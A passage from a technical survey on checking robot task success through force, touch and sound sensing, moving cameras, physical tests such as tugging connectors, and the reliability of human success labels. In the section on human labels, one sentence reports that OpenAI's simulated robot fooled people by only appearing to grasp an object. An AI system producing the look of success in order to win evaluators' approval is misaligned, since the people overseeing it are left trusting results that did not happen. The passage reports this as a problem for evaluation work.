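| Holding | 10 N | 10 N |

The final force reading is the same in both cases because the bottom of the hole and the rim push back equally hard, so that reading alone is no better than a final video frame for telling them apart. The two cases differ in the brief drop in force and in how far the gripper sank after first touching the board, which can be calculated from the robot's joint angles.

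Even the full trace can look right when the task has failed. If the peg stays on the rim but slides up between the fingers, the force drops and the gripper sinks, as they do in a successful insertion. A fingertip sensor would show the slip. A peg in the wrong hole can produce the right trace from start to finish, and only a camera or a known hole position would reveal the mistake.

Real recordings contain the same pattern. *REASSEMBLE* (Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues, 2025) averages the vertical force over all its recordings of one action, inserting a waterproof connector. The gripper moved freely for the first 20% of the action, then made contact and searched for the alignment until about 75%. The force then dipped as the plug lined up with the socket, and the gripper kept pushing until the connector snapped into place. Because the average covers all the recordings, it does not show what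 the force looks like in a failed insertion.

In another action, placing a peg, the force trace showed the peg's weight until the gripper opened, about 80% of the way through. The force then returned almost to zero, which is direct evidence that the gripper released the peg.

### Assembly recorded with force and sound

REASSEMBLE, from which FailBench took its assembly attempts, contains 781 minutes of a robot arm picking up, inserting, removing and placing 17 parts, including pegs, gears and electrical connectors. Of the 4,551 actions, 516 failed, and insertions failed most often. Besides three ordinary cameras, the researchers used a wrist force and torque sensor, a microphone on the gripper and two more on the external cameras. They also recorded joint effort, gripper opening and the output of an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames.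 In one recording, a peg stuck after insertion, and the event data clearly showed it moving when the robot nudged it free.

The people steering the robot arm could feel contact through their control handle, which passed back 35% of the force measured at the arm's wrist. This helped them tell whether a peg had lined up with its hole.

Navasardyan and colleagues gave their judges only the images, without the force or sound recordings, so it is unknown how much those would have helped. No judge scored above 0.60 in the main test. Despite the low scores, the images may have contained enough evidence to judge success. Sliwowski and colleagues checked by hand that their success labels matched the events in the videos, which suggests that people could often see the outcome. To test whether the judges lacked evidence or failed to use what was visible, researchers could run one judge on the same 124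 attempts with and without the force trace.

Sliwowski and colleagues trained their own monitor using only the wrist camera and report an accuracy of 96%. They labelled images from early in an action as "conditions for starting met" and images from the last 5% as "effect achieved", so the monitor mainly had to tell the beginning of an action from its end. This is much easier than judging a peg on the rim, which looks like the end of the action. In preliminary work on a different problem, dividing long recordings into actions, combining images with sound, force, gripper and position data improved the results.

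### Touch before the lift

Calandra and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison of vision and touch on the same grasps. A robot arm with a GelSight sensor on each of its two fingers made 9,269 attempts to pick up 106 objects, with a randomly chosen grip force. Each network received data from before the grasp and from the moment the fingers closed, while the object was still on the table. It predicted whether the object would still be in the hand two seconds after the lift. No object appeared in both the training and the test set.

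| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 61.8% |
| Colour images | 68.8% |
| Average change in the touch images | 72.7% |
| Depth images | 73.2% |
| Touch images | 75.6% |
| Colour and touch images | 77.8% |

Adding touch to colour images removed 29% of the errors. A depth camera alone achieved almost half of that reduction, but the researchers did not test depth and touch together. The third row reports a crude measure of how strongly the object dents the gel, yet this measure predicted the outcome better than the colour images did.

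The robot also used the predictions to choose grasps. It closed its hand at random positions around an object and lifted only when the network gave the grasp a success probability above 0.9. In ten trials on each of 12 new objects, it succeeded 94% of the time using vision and touch, and 80% using vision alone. Using vision alone, it sometimes lifted when one finger was not touching the object, but it never did so when it also used touch. Most trials needed two or three grasps, but one needed 45.

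These results concern predicting whether a grasp will succeed, which is harder than judging it afterwards. After the lift, a camera can often see whether the object is in the air, so the nine-point gain from touch would probably shrink. It might persist for small objects that the hand encloses completely. The labels also favoured touch somewhat, because another network produced most of them from images taken after the lift by the same GelSight sensors that supplied the touch input. The researchers corrected only the ambiguous and visibly wrong cases manually.

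Touch-based judgments can also predict success too often. In *Tactile Model O* (2019), a neural network used touch data from a three-fingered hand to predict whether a grasp would hold. It recognised 98% of the good grasps but wrongly classed 18% of the failed ones as good. If 20 grasps in 100 were good, it would predict about 34 successes, about 14 of them false. Predictions tended to be correct when the grip force was high or low. The paper notes that loosely held objects give poorer touch data, so the sensor is least reliable on the weak grips that cameras also tend to miss.

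*The Role of Tactile Sensing for Learning Reach and Grasp* (2025) examined which kind of touch data helps a robot learn to grasp with two fingers when its vision is imperfect. Touch mattered, but fine spatial resolution did not seem necessary. The direction of the overall contact force appeared more useful than readings from many separate points. The paper suggests this may be because a two-fingered gripper can hardly move an object within its grasp, so the finding may not apply to more dexterous hands.

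### Sound added to images

Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2020), in *FINO-Net*, trained a network to detect failures from colour images, depth images and sound. A two-armed Baxter robot pushed, placed, stacked and poured in 229 attempts, with a camera on its head and a microphone on its torso. Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023), in *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*, repeated the comparison on an enlarged set of 324 attempts. The published rates fit test sets of 72 and 37 attempts, which give these numbers of correct verdicts:

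| Evidence | FINO-Net, 2020 | Older image network (VGG), 2020 | FINO-Net, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 61 of 72 | 65 of 72 | 28 of 37 |
| Colour and depth | 64 of 72 | 65 of 72 | 28 of 37 |
| Sound alone | 63 of 72 | not tested | 24 of 37 |
| Colour, depth and sound | 71 of 72 | 68 of 72 | 32 of 37 |

Accuracy with all three kinds of evidence fell from the 99% reported in 2020 to 86%, and accuracy with sound alone fell from 88% to 65%. The 2020 figures may be too optimistic because they are the highest scores obtained during training. Sound still improved the verdicts in every comparison, although a net gain of four attempts out of 37 could easily be due to chance.

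The researchers' choice of frames probably increased the value of sound. Software removed frames in which the arm blocked the camera, then took four from the approach and four from the retreat. The network therefore received almost no images of the manipulation, while the microphone recorded all of it. A full video might have shown some of the collisions that only the audio captured. Where the arm blocks the view throughout, more frames would not help, and sound would keep its advantage.

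The 2020 experiment also supports waiting until the robot has withdrawn before judging success. When Inceoglu and colleagues fed frames from different parts of an attempt to the network, the frames from just after the arm withdrew were the most informative.

### Sound as text for a language model

A language model can use sound without processing audio itself. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, first cut out the parts of a recording that were louder than a threshold. A network called AudioCLIP then turned each sound *s* and each label *l* on a prepared list, such as "something drops", into lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. The label with the highest cosine similarity won:

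*C*(*s*, *l*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Software wrote that label into a timestamped log, next to a description of what the camera showed, and GPT-4 used the log to explain the failure.

In one simulated example, a robot has to put a pot of water on a stove. At 44 seconds it reaches the burner with an empty gripper, which shows that something went wrong but not when. The log entry at 36 seconds contains "something drops" and an empty gripper, so GPT-4 can conclude that the robot dropped the pot on the way. Sound can also reveal whether a burner is on when the pot blocks the view of it.

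Liu and colleagues tested the system with and without sound on 30 real failures. The percentages they report correspond to 16 execution failures, such as dropping an object, and 14 planning failures, in which the robot followed a wrong plan.

| | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
| Execution failures explained correctly | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Execution failures located in time | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
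| Planning failures explained correctly | 11 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Planning failures located in time | 11 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Sound did not help with planning failures, which makes sense because turning on the wrong burner may not sound unusual. The gains on execution failures are plausible but are based on three or four cases. Because the test included only failed attempts, it does not measure how often a harmless noise would make the system reject a success.

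These are the recordings in which Gemma described a dropped apple as being in the bowl. FailBench supplied them without sound, but the original dataset includes it. Researchers could add a line such as "something drops at 63 seconds" to Gemma's prompt and see whether its verdict changes.

Few later studies compare a language model's answers with and without such sensors. TouchBench, described earlier, does, but it has no questions about whether a robot completed a task. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) reran REFLECT without sound because the robot had no microphone, which may have lowered REFLECT's score in that comparison. Qi and colleagues leave force and joint readings for future versions of ARMOR and suggest that these readings may capture a wider range of failures.

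*Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) instead examines whether a VLM's answers reflect the evidence in its input. It studies failures in two-armed robot tool use, where one possible cause is the timing of one arm relative to the other. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on fixed data, tests whether a cause can be read from each sensor's data and from the VLM's internal state. The probes can reveal two problems that a better sensor would not fix. If a probe finds the cause in the force data but not in the VLM's state, the model has lost the evidence. If a probe finds the cause in the state but the answer is wrong, the evidence was available to the model but not reflected in its answer.

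### Drift, wear and the wrong object

A force sensor's zero point can drift, and a drift of 0.5 N can make an empty gripper seem to hold a 50 g peg. The gripper's own weight causes larger errors. Tilting a 1 kg gripper by 10° puts 1.7 N of its weight on the sensor's sideways axes, which could look like a jammed peg. Accelerating it upwards at 1 m/s² adds as much force as a 100 g load. Sliwowski and colleagues therefore held the gripper in six orientations and calculated its mass, its centre of mass and the sensor's constant error. Comparing readings from just before and just after release, with the arm still, also cancels most of the drift.

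Soft touch sensors wear out, and Calandra and colleagues had to replace torn gels during data collection. Each new gel slightly changes the network's input. The finger whose gel they replaced less often gave slightly better predictions (75.3% against 73.8%), but that difference is within the statistical uncertainty. Using both fingers instead of the better one added only 0.3 percentage points.

Microphones also record the robot's motors and other sounds in the room. REFLECT always picks the closest label on its list, so it may log a slammed door as a dropped object. It may also miss a soft toy landing on a towel because the sound is too quiet.

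Contact with the wrong object can produce a convincing signal. In Sliwowski and colleagues' own trials, a robot failed to remove a large gear from its board in two of ten attempts, when the gripper closed on the plate that holds the gear. The fingers had stopped on something solid and the wrist would have met resistance, as with a tight gear. But the camera is sometimes the weaker sensor. The researchers note that the round and square pegs look alike but produce different joint and gripper readings, whereas cables feel similar and look different.

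Extra sensors do not always add useful evidence. In Bedi's simulation, force data did not measurably improve on joint data, and adding depth data did not improve the VGG-based network in the 2020 sound experiment. Wang and colleagues equipped the humanoid in RoboTacDex with fingertip force sensors, but the baseline policies they tested used only head-camera images and joint readings, so the policies' success rates do not measure the value of touch.

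The best reason to add a second kind of sensor is that its errors may be unrelated to the camera's. Suppose a camera judge recognises 95% of successes and passes 40% of failures, while a touch judge recognises 98% and passes 18%, as in *Tactile Model O*. If their errors are independent, requiring both to report success recognises 93% of successes and passes 7% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.93. In the earlier example, two cameras facing the same closed fingers reached only 0.79. The gain would be smaller if many of the failures were weak grips, because a weak grip can look firm on camera and also give poor touch data.

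## Active inspection by moving the camera or testing the object

The sensors described so far collect evidence while the robot does its task. A robot can also act just to find out how the task went, by moving a camera around its closed hand or pulling on a plug to see whether it comes out. *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) surveys robots that handle objects in order to perceive them, and points out that such contact creates a signal that would not otherwise exist. A fully seated plug and one a millimetre short may look the same from every side but respond differently to a pull.

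### Choosing the next view

Suppose a front camera leaves a judge 50% confident that a cup is standing on a shelf, and the robot has time for one more view, from the side or from above. Assume the side view looks like a success in 95% of real successes and 10% of failures. The view from above hides the cup's height, so it looks like a success in 90% of real successes and 70% of failures.

If the probability of success is *p*, the judge's uncertainty in bits is

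*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H* is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. The expected information from a view is the average amount by which the view reduces *H*.

| | Side view | View from above |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the image looks like a success | 52.5% | 80% |
| Probability of success if it does | 90% | 56% |
| Probability of success if it does not | 5% | 25% |
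| Expected information | 0.62 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Chance of a correct verdict afterwards | 92.5% | 60% |

The robot should therefore move the camera to the side, unless that takes far longer or risks hitting the cup.

To make this choice, software has to predict how informative each view will be before the camera moves. *A General One-Shot Multimodal Active Perception Framework for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) samples possible viewpoints and scores them with a task-specific function. Many older methods choose the view that covers the most unseen surface. Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, object that this criterion does not identify the view needed to tell whether one object is inside another. For example, a view of the back of the shelf could cover a lot of new surface without showing the cup's base.

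The camera also has to change position, because turning it about its optical centre brings new parts of the scene into the picture but does not reveal anything hidden behind a finger.

Sometimes it is easier to move the object than the camera. In *ActiveArena* (2026), a benchmark for active perception, a robot can get a clearer view of a T-shirt's size label by moving either the shirt or the camera. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) describes a robot that holds its gripper in front of a red table tennis racket, so that a simple colour test can show whether the gripper has picked up a small part.

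### Looking again after each step

Oloo and colleagues built VAP-TAMP, a system that checks the result of each action and moves the robot if the view is inadequate. After the robot picks up a cup, for example, a VLM answers five differently worded versions of the question "Is the robot holding the cup?", and the system uses the majority answer. If the answers agree, the VLM also assesses whether the view is good enough. If the answers disagree or the view is inadequate, the VLM picks a direction, such as left, above or closer, and the robot moves that way and repeats the check.

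On four household tasks with a real robot, VAP-TAMP succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts. OK-Robot, which also uses a VLM to handle problems but does not seek better views, succeeded in 76%, and a third system in 69%. These rates measure task success, not how often each system's verdicts were correct. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a survey, warns that task outcomes alone do not show whether an improvement came from better views or from another part of the system. That warning applies here because VAP-TAMP and OK-Robot differ in more than their use of the camera.

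Oloo and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the camera stayed fixed relative to the robot's base. Checking both before and after each action gave an average success rate of 66.5%, compared with 53.0% for checking only afterwards and 41.5% for checking only beforehand. Concrete questions about the scene worked better than asking whether the robot had successfully performed the action, as Du and colleagues did. A judge could use such questions without moving a camera.

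A weakness of VAP-TAMP is that it relies on the VLM to judge whether a view is sufficient. The VLM may give the same wrong answer to five rewordings of a question about a misleading image, and then rate the view as sufficient. When VAP-TAMP reaches its view limit, it accepts the latest majority answer even if the view is still inadequate. In that case, it would be better for a judge of success to return "can't tell".

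### A benchmark with blocked views

*Recovering the View* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots can restore a blocked view during a task. Its simulated benchmark, BAVO-Bench, has five tasks for two arms: handing over a cube, stacking blocks, putting an object in a drawer, sliding out and lifting a flat tool, and sweeping an object into a dustpan. A third arm carries the only camera. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality, moving the camera whenever something blocked the view.

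Software places a thin box between the camera and the object that matters at that moment, leaving at most two of the object's pixels visible. The box stays there until the next blockage, so the robot has to move the camera to see past it. All the demonstrations used the "stage" schedule, in which blockages occur at the start and at two fixed points in the task. In the "random-time" schedule, they occur at the start and up to six more times at unpredictable moments.

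To measure visibility, software counts the object's visible pixels with the box in place and divides by the number the same camera would see without the box. It then subtracts the visibility measured by a camera that stayed where it was when the blockage began. The average difference over the next 2.4 seconds is the visibility gained by moving the camera.

| Policy | Success, no blockage | Success, stage | Success, random-time | Visibility gain, random-time |
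|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10.3% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 19.1% |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 34.4% |
| ManiFlow | 45.7% | 60.7% | 15.0% | 28.6% |
| A-FAR (the researchers' own) | 50.0% | 69.7% | 20.3% | 34.8% |

All four policies did better with stage blockages than with a clear view, presumably because they had trained only on demonstrations with such blockages.

A camera that saw nothing for the first 1.56 seconds and the whole object for the remaining 0.84 would also score a gain of 35%, so that score does not mean the camera ended up seeing only a third of the object.

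Restoring the view often did not lead to success. π0.5 and A-FAR had almost equal visibility gains, but when the view was blocked at random times, π0.5 succeeded in 4% of attempts and A-FAR in 20%. In block stacking, A-FAR had a visibility gain of 33.5% but never succeeded with random-time blockages. Luo and colleagues attribute this to interruptions that disrupted the fine alignment of the blocks.

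A judge may benefit more from a restored view because it does not have to align anything. But it can also fail to use what the camera shows, as Gemma did with the grapes on the table. BAVO-Bench does not measure how often this would happen, because nothing in it judges success from images.

The visibility measure also does not account for self-occlusion. If the fingers hide 90% of a cup, they hide it with or without the box, so a camera that sees the remaining 10% gets the maximum score. Even when most of the cup is visible, its base may be hidden.

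All four policies could move the camera, so the benchmark does not measure how much moving it helped. The tests on a real robot have the same limitation. In those tests, A-FAR succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts with blocked views, and the next best policy succeeded in 13.

### Moving and fixed cameras on the same demonstrations

*TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026) compared a moving head camera with a fixed camera in simulation, using two humanoid robots. Both cameras recorded the same demonstrations. Spigler then trained one policy to use and steer the head camera and another to use the fixed camera. Both policies also had wrist cameras. The fixed camera could see the whole workspace, while the head camera had a narrower view and had to turn. Each figure comes from 96 attempts.

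| Task | GR1T2 robot: moving / fixed | Reachy2 robot: moving / fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Read a coloured card, then lift the matching object | 87.5% / 59.4% | 52.1% / 7.3% |
| Wait for a green light, then lift | 65.6% / 88.5% | 55.2% / 13.5% |
| Find a red cube in clutter | 41.7% / 32.3% | 50.0% / 20.8% |
| Find a named object in clutter | 22.9% / 13.5% | 18.8% / 10.4% |
| Find a named object on three shelves | 17.7% / 0.0% | 17.7% / 14.6% |
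| Average | 47.1% / 38.8% | 38.8% / 13.3% |

Spigler retrained the GR1T2 policies twice, and the moving camera's average lead ranged from 8 to 23 percentage points across the three runs. In the green-light task, the results ranged from a 23-point lead for the fixed camera to a 37-point lead for the moving one, so the table's figures for that task are not evidence that either camera is better.

A moving camera also introduces error. When the GR1T2's arms and head started in unfamiliar positions, the average fell from 47% to 2% with the moving camera and from 39% to 10% with the fixed one.

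The results suggest that a movable camera could help a judge when the evidence is small or elsewhere in the room. They don't show whether it would help with hidden contact, because, as Spigler notes, TAVIS does not cover looking at contact during manipulation, such as inspecting an insertion.

*Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses one arm of a two-armed robot to hold the camera while the other arm grasps the object. The camera arm moves when something blocks the view of the object or gripper. The robot succeeded in 94% of grasps, compared with 64% with a fixed camera and 76% with a simpler way of adjusting the view. The 94% success rate also depends on a new method of steering the gripper from the camera image.

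### Choosing where to look within an image

*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed stereo camera and software that warps the images to centre on a chosen point, keeping more detail near that point. The robot used this method for seven real tasks, such as capping a marker and pushing a straw through a lid.

| Policy input | All seven tasks | Wrist view clear | Held object blocks wrist view |
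|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stereo camera | 27% | not given | not given |
| Fixed camera and wrist cameras | 52% | 64% | 22% |
| EyeRobot 2.0, no wrist cameras | 67% | 69% | 48% |

The last column covers two tasks with 25 attempts each. When the researchers removed the extra detail at the centre, overall success dropped from 67% to 47%.

For a judge, this is closer to cropping an image than to getting a new view, and it has the same limits. The camera in the first version, *Eye, Robot* (Kerr, Hari and colleagues, 2025), physically turned. It found a towel outside its initial view in 87% of trials, taking 1.8 seconds on average. Turning the camera would help a judge find an object that is out of frame, but not see one hidden behind the gripper.

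A robot can also remove the obstruction when moving the camera alone would be of little use. In *Vision in Action* (2025), a robot opens a bag and moves its head camera to look inside.

### Testing the object

A physical test checks whether an object responds as it should if the task succeeded.

| Test | Hypothesis | Signal | How it can mislead | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | The gripper holds the object | Object rises, or the load on the arm increases | A weak grip survives a slow lift | Object falls |
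| Shake | The grip will survive transport | Object stays in place in the hand | The shake is too gentle or in the wrong direction | Object flies off or spills |
| Tug a connector | The plug is latched | Force rises but the plug does not move | Friction holds an unlatched plug, or the fingers slip | Pulled-out plug, torn cable |
| Push a drawer | The drawer is closed | Force rises with no further movement | Something inside blocks the drawer | Crushed contents |
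| Nudge a stack | The stack is stable | Blocks stay in place | The push misses the weak direction | Stack falls |

A hold time or a second measurement makes a lifting test stricter. *GRASPA 1.0* (2020), a protocol for comparing grasping systems, requires the robot to lift an object 15 cm and hold it for at least five seconds. It then tests the grip separately by moving the arm along a fixed path. *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (2018) describes a robot that weighs what it has lifted, because an earlier version had picked up wrongly identified items. If the weight is within 5 g or 10% of the expected value, the robot keeps the item. Otherwise, it drops it and counts a failure. The weight check catches many wrong or doubled items, but a 40 g item picked up along with a 500 g one would pass.

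Shaking lifted objects shows how many the robot holds too weakly. In *2D and 3D Grasp Planners for the GET Asymmetrical Gripper* (2026), the arm swings back and forth twice at each of two accelerations, then turns the gripper 90 degrees and repeats the test.

| Gripper and planning method | Lifted | Still held after shaking | Share of lifted objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two narrow fingers, simple planner | 70% | 55% | 21% |
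| Two wide fingers, simple planner | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| GET gripper, simple planner | 65% | 60% | 8% |
| GET gripper, 2D planner | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| GET gripper, 3D planner | 100% | 95% | 5% |

If success means that the grip survives this shake, the last column gives the percentage of grasps passing the lift test that were false successes. With the same simple planner, the narrow fingers did better than the GET gripper on lifting but worse after shaking. However, the percentages are consistent with 20 attempts per row, and if that is the sample size, a five-point difference is a single grasp.

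In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) argue that the force-sensor labels in Pinto and Gupta's earlier experiment often counted unstable grasps as good. Because one shake cannot test a grasp in every direction, they trained a second neural network to choose the shake most likely to dislodge the object, from 15 combinations of hand position and direction. In another version, the robot's other arm tried to snatch the object away. A policy trained against such an opponent grasped 82% of unfamiliar objects, compared with 68% for a policy trained without one.

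The shake moved the hand at 2 Hz with an amplitude of 25 mm. For a smooth oscillation, the peak acceleration is about 4 m/s², or 40% of gravity, so a grip that holds through the shake could still fail when the arm stops more abruptly. *Tactile Regrasp* (2018) gives partial credit. A grasp that holds through a four-second shake scores 1, and one that fails after three seconds scores 0.375.

For connectors, *High-speed electrical connector assembly by structured compliance in a finray-effect gripper* (2023) suggests testing an insertion by pushing the cable, pulling it and pushing it again, but gives no error rates for this test. In *Contact Harness* (2026), a VLM controls a robot that inserts 15 types of connector. The robot may let go of the plug only when the forces have fallen nearly to their starting level and several views show that the plug has engaged. It then grips the plug from behind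 and pushes again. This push can complete a partial insertion, but it does not test whether the plug would resist a pull.

Some results can be checked without disturbing them. In *Towards High Precision* (2025), a robot inserts part of an injection device. The part sits lower when it is the right way round, so measuring its height afterwards shows whether the insertion succeeded.

Stacks are harder to test safely. If the top block weighs 100 g and the friction coefficient is 0.4, a sideways push of about 0.4 N makes it slide. That is less than the 0.5 N drift in the earlier force-sensor example, so the robot would have to compare readings from just before and during the push. Otherwise, it could move the block before detecting contact.

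### What a tug is worth

Suppose a judge is 70% confident from the images that a plug is seated. The robot then tugs it gently. Assume that a seated plug holds 98% of the time, and that friction holds an unseated one 15% of the time. If the plug holds, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(seated | held) = (0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.15) = 0.686 / 0.731 ≈ 0.94

If the plug comes out, the probability that it had been seated is 0.014/0.269, or about 5%. For 100 plugs, the average results would be:

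| | Holds | Comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Seated before the tug | 68.6 | 1.4 |
| Not seated before the tug | 4.5 | 25.5 |

A judge that passes all 100 plugs without the test reports 30 false successes. The test reduces these to 4.5 but also pulls out 1.4 good plugs.

Suppose a tug takes 3 seconds, reinserting a plug takes 20 seconds, and fixing a bad connection found later takes 2 minutes. Without tugs, repairs take 60 minutes per 100 plugs. With tugs, testing, reinsertion and the remaining repairs take about 23 minutes if every reinsertion works, which saves about 22 seconds per plug. But if a damaged connector takes 30 minutes to replace, tugging loses time overall if more than about 1.2% of tugs cause damage.

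The tug test is less useful when the robot is already reliable. If 99 of 100 plugs are seated, tugging every plug pulls out about two good ones for every bad one it finds, and the total time rises from two minutes to about six. In that case, the robot should tug only the plugs that look doubtful in the images.

Repeating a tug test on a plug may not help much, because friction that held an unseated plug the first time will probably hold it again. The second result is therefore not independent evidence.

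### When the test changes the result

The 5% probability above applies to the plug before the tug. Once the plug has come out, it is not seated, even if it was before. A judgment about whether the device works now must therefore be based on the plug's state after the tug.

A test can also turn a failure into a success. If a policy leaves a drawer 1 cm open and the robot pushes the drawer to check, the push closes it. Counting the attempt as a success would then credit the policy for something the test did. Software can avoid this by recording how far the drawer moved during the push and storing the result of the attempt separately from the final state.

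*SGTM 2.0* (Shivakumar, Viswanath and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-armed robot that removes one or two knots from a 2.7 m cable. Before it ends the task, the robot lifts the cable, moves its ends apart and looks for knots at several points during the movement. This also shakes out loose loops that could look like knots. When the robot is unsure where to pull, a full untangling movement could tighten a knot, so in some unclear cases it moves its hands only 5 cm farther apart and looks again.

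The robot removed the knots in 83% of attempts, compared with 58% for its predecessor in *Autonomously Untangling Long Cables* (2022), although the new system had other improvements too. In 70% of attempts, it removed every knot and correctly declared the job done. If the two percentages cover the same attempts, the robot did not correctly declare the job done for about one in six of the cables it untangled. The 70% figure does not measure how often the robot declared success with a knot still in the cable.

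After a test, a second look will show only changes the camera can see. A shake may loosen the grip without making the object fall, and a tug may weaken a latch without opening it. Even gently shaking a full cup of coffee could cause the spill the robot was supposed to avoid.

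## Human labels of robot success

Most tests of a judge count its verdict as correct when it matches a human label, but the person who gave the label may have had the same blocked view, such as a hand in front of a cup. People did much better than models on Feng and colleagues' questions about robot images, but they can't see evidence that is missing from a picture either. For this reason, OpenAI's simulated robot was able to fool people by only appearing to grasp an object. The reliability of a human label therefore depends partly on where the person was watching from.

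### At the robot or in front of a recording

Someone standing beside the robot can bend down to look under a cup or lift it, but an annotator who has only the recording sees the same images as a model judge.

| | Person at the robot | Annotator with the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper hides the object | Can look from another side or touch the object | Sees only what the cameras saw |
| Success and failure look alike from one angle | Can step sideways | Needs a second camera |
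| Brief knock or spill | May be looking elsewhere and cannot replay it | Can replay it if a camera caught it |
| Object falls a minute later | May still be there to see it | Recording has usually ended |
| Which policy is running | Often knows | Easy to hide |

In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark run on low-cost SO-101 arms, an operator at the robot resets the scene before each attempt and afterwards marks it as successful, suboptimal or failed. "Suboptimal" means that the robot reached the goal but with a poor-quality finish. Operators gave this grade to 89 of 2,518 attempts (3.5%), or 11% of those that reached the goal. The ACT policy has a higher success rate than MolmoAct 2 (19.2% to 18.9%) if suboptimal attempts count as failures, but a lower one (21.1% to 21.7%) if they count as successes. With 360 attempts per policy, both gaps are well within chance.

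Even an operator on site may not look closely. Each operator supervised three robots at once and spent an estimated 10 seconds of active work per attempt, including the reset. Operators entered their scores in a control panel that also showed the video, so they may have judged some attempts from the screen. The benchmark enforced no fixed time limit, so operators decided when to count an unfinished attempt as a failure.

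The released recordings show less than the operator could see. One robot's front camera was misaligned for six of the seven policies, and a wrist camera on another was slightly blurry for the same six. The researchers cut successful and suboptimal recordings at the moment of completion, so the recordings don't show whether the result lasted. If the failed attempts kept their idle endings, a judge could also learn to infer the label from that difference.

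RoboArena divides evaluation among seven institutions. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, its evaluators made double-blind comparisons between pairs of policies, covering 600 attempts and seven policies. Blinding keeps evaluators' expectations about a policy from affecting their verdicts, but it does not help them see a hidden object. Lee and colleagues explain that the evaluators also choose the tasks and score each attempt's progress from 0 to 100. According to *ArmnetBench v0.1*, evaluators compare pairs because success rates from different sites are not comparable. However, a preference does not show whether either robot succeeded, because an evaluator can prefer one even when both leave the cup on the floor.

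Navasardyan and colleagues describe two other approaches. The group that recorded RH20T rated the quality of roughly 110,000 attempts in which people steered the robot. For ManipulationNet, a central committee verifies every performance that a team submits. A committee can apply one standard to all laboratories, but unless its members visit the robot, they depend on the evidence they receive.

In *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), the operator assigns the score from the recorded final state, then checks it against the task's scoring rules and any notes on failures. The only video that the benchmark's checklist mentions comes from the wrist camera. The operator is therefore judging from the final frame and can miss the same things as a model that does so.

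### An operator's scores checked against the recordings

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how often an operator's scores disagreed with recordings of the attempts. An SO-101 arm had to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds, and one operator scored 1,340 attempts on the spot. Cowling then used the joint and camera recordings to check whether the arm had moved, whether the ball had ever been between the gripper's fingers, and whether it was still on the table at the end.

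The recordings did not match the sheet in 27 cases (2.0%). Sixteen labels changed from success to failure, six changed from failure to success, and five remained failures but changed category. Ten of the changes came from five pairs of neighbouring rows that the operator had swapped or shifted. The operator had probably seen those outcomes correctly but entered them in the wrong place.

If each pair swapped a success with a failure, the other changes included eleven false successes and one false failure. Models showed a similar bias towards success in FailBench. But false successes may also be easier to find with this check, because an arm that never moved cannot have succeeded, while a ball missing from the table could be in the basket or on the floor. The operator also knew which policy was running and decided twelve doubtful cases after watching the video.

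It is easy to see whether a ball is in a basket, so a 2% label error rate is probably too low for tasks such as seating a plug. In the ball task, label errors mattered less than the robot's inconsistency. When Cowling reran the same trained policies with the same ball positions, the outcome changed in 40 of 120 cases.

### Agreement between annotators

When two people label the same attempts, the share on which they agree can be misleading. If successes are rare, two annotators who mostly write "failure" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

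κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of attempts on which they agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall success rate but assigned the labels at random. A κ of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 attempts:

| | B: success | B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: success | 15 | 5 | 20 |
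| A: failure | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 attempts, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.90. By chance, both would write "success" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "failure" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. If each annotator had called half of the attempts successes, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

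In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025), two engineers watched 908 videos of simulated attempts and graded each as high, medium or low quality. They worked from written definitions with examples, and a third person settled disagreements. The reported kappa is "85%", presumably 0.85, which would mean the engineers disagreed on about one attempt in ten.

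All 908 attempts had already passed the simulator's success checker, so that figure does not measure agreement on success. For picking up an object, the checker required only a 2 cm lift for five frames. The definition of low quality includes attempts in which the object fell and stayed down, which someone judging success from the last frame would call failures. The engineers might have agreed more often on a simple choice between success and failure, or less often if the set had included many near misses.

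Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, used these grades to test two VLMs. Neither model matched the reference category in more than 48% of videos on any task. The engineers disagreed far too little to explain such low scores. The test took its success and failure labels from the simulator, so it provides no evidence on how well people agree about whether a robot succeeded or failed.

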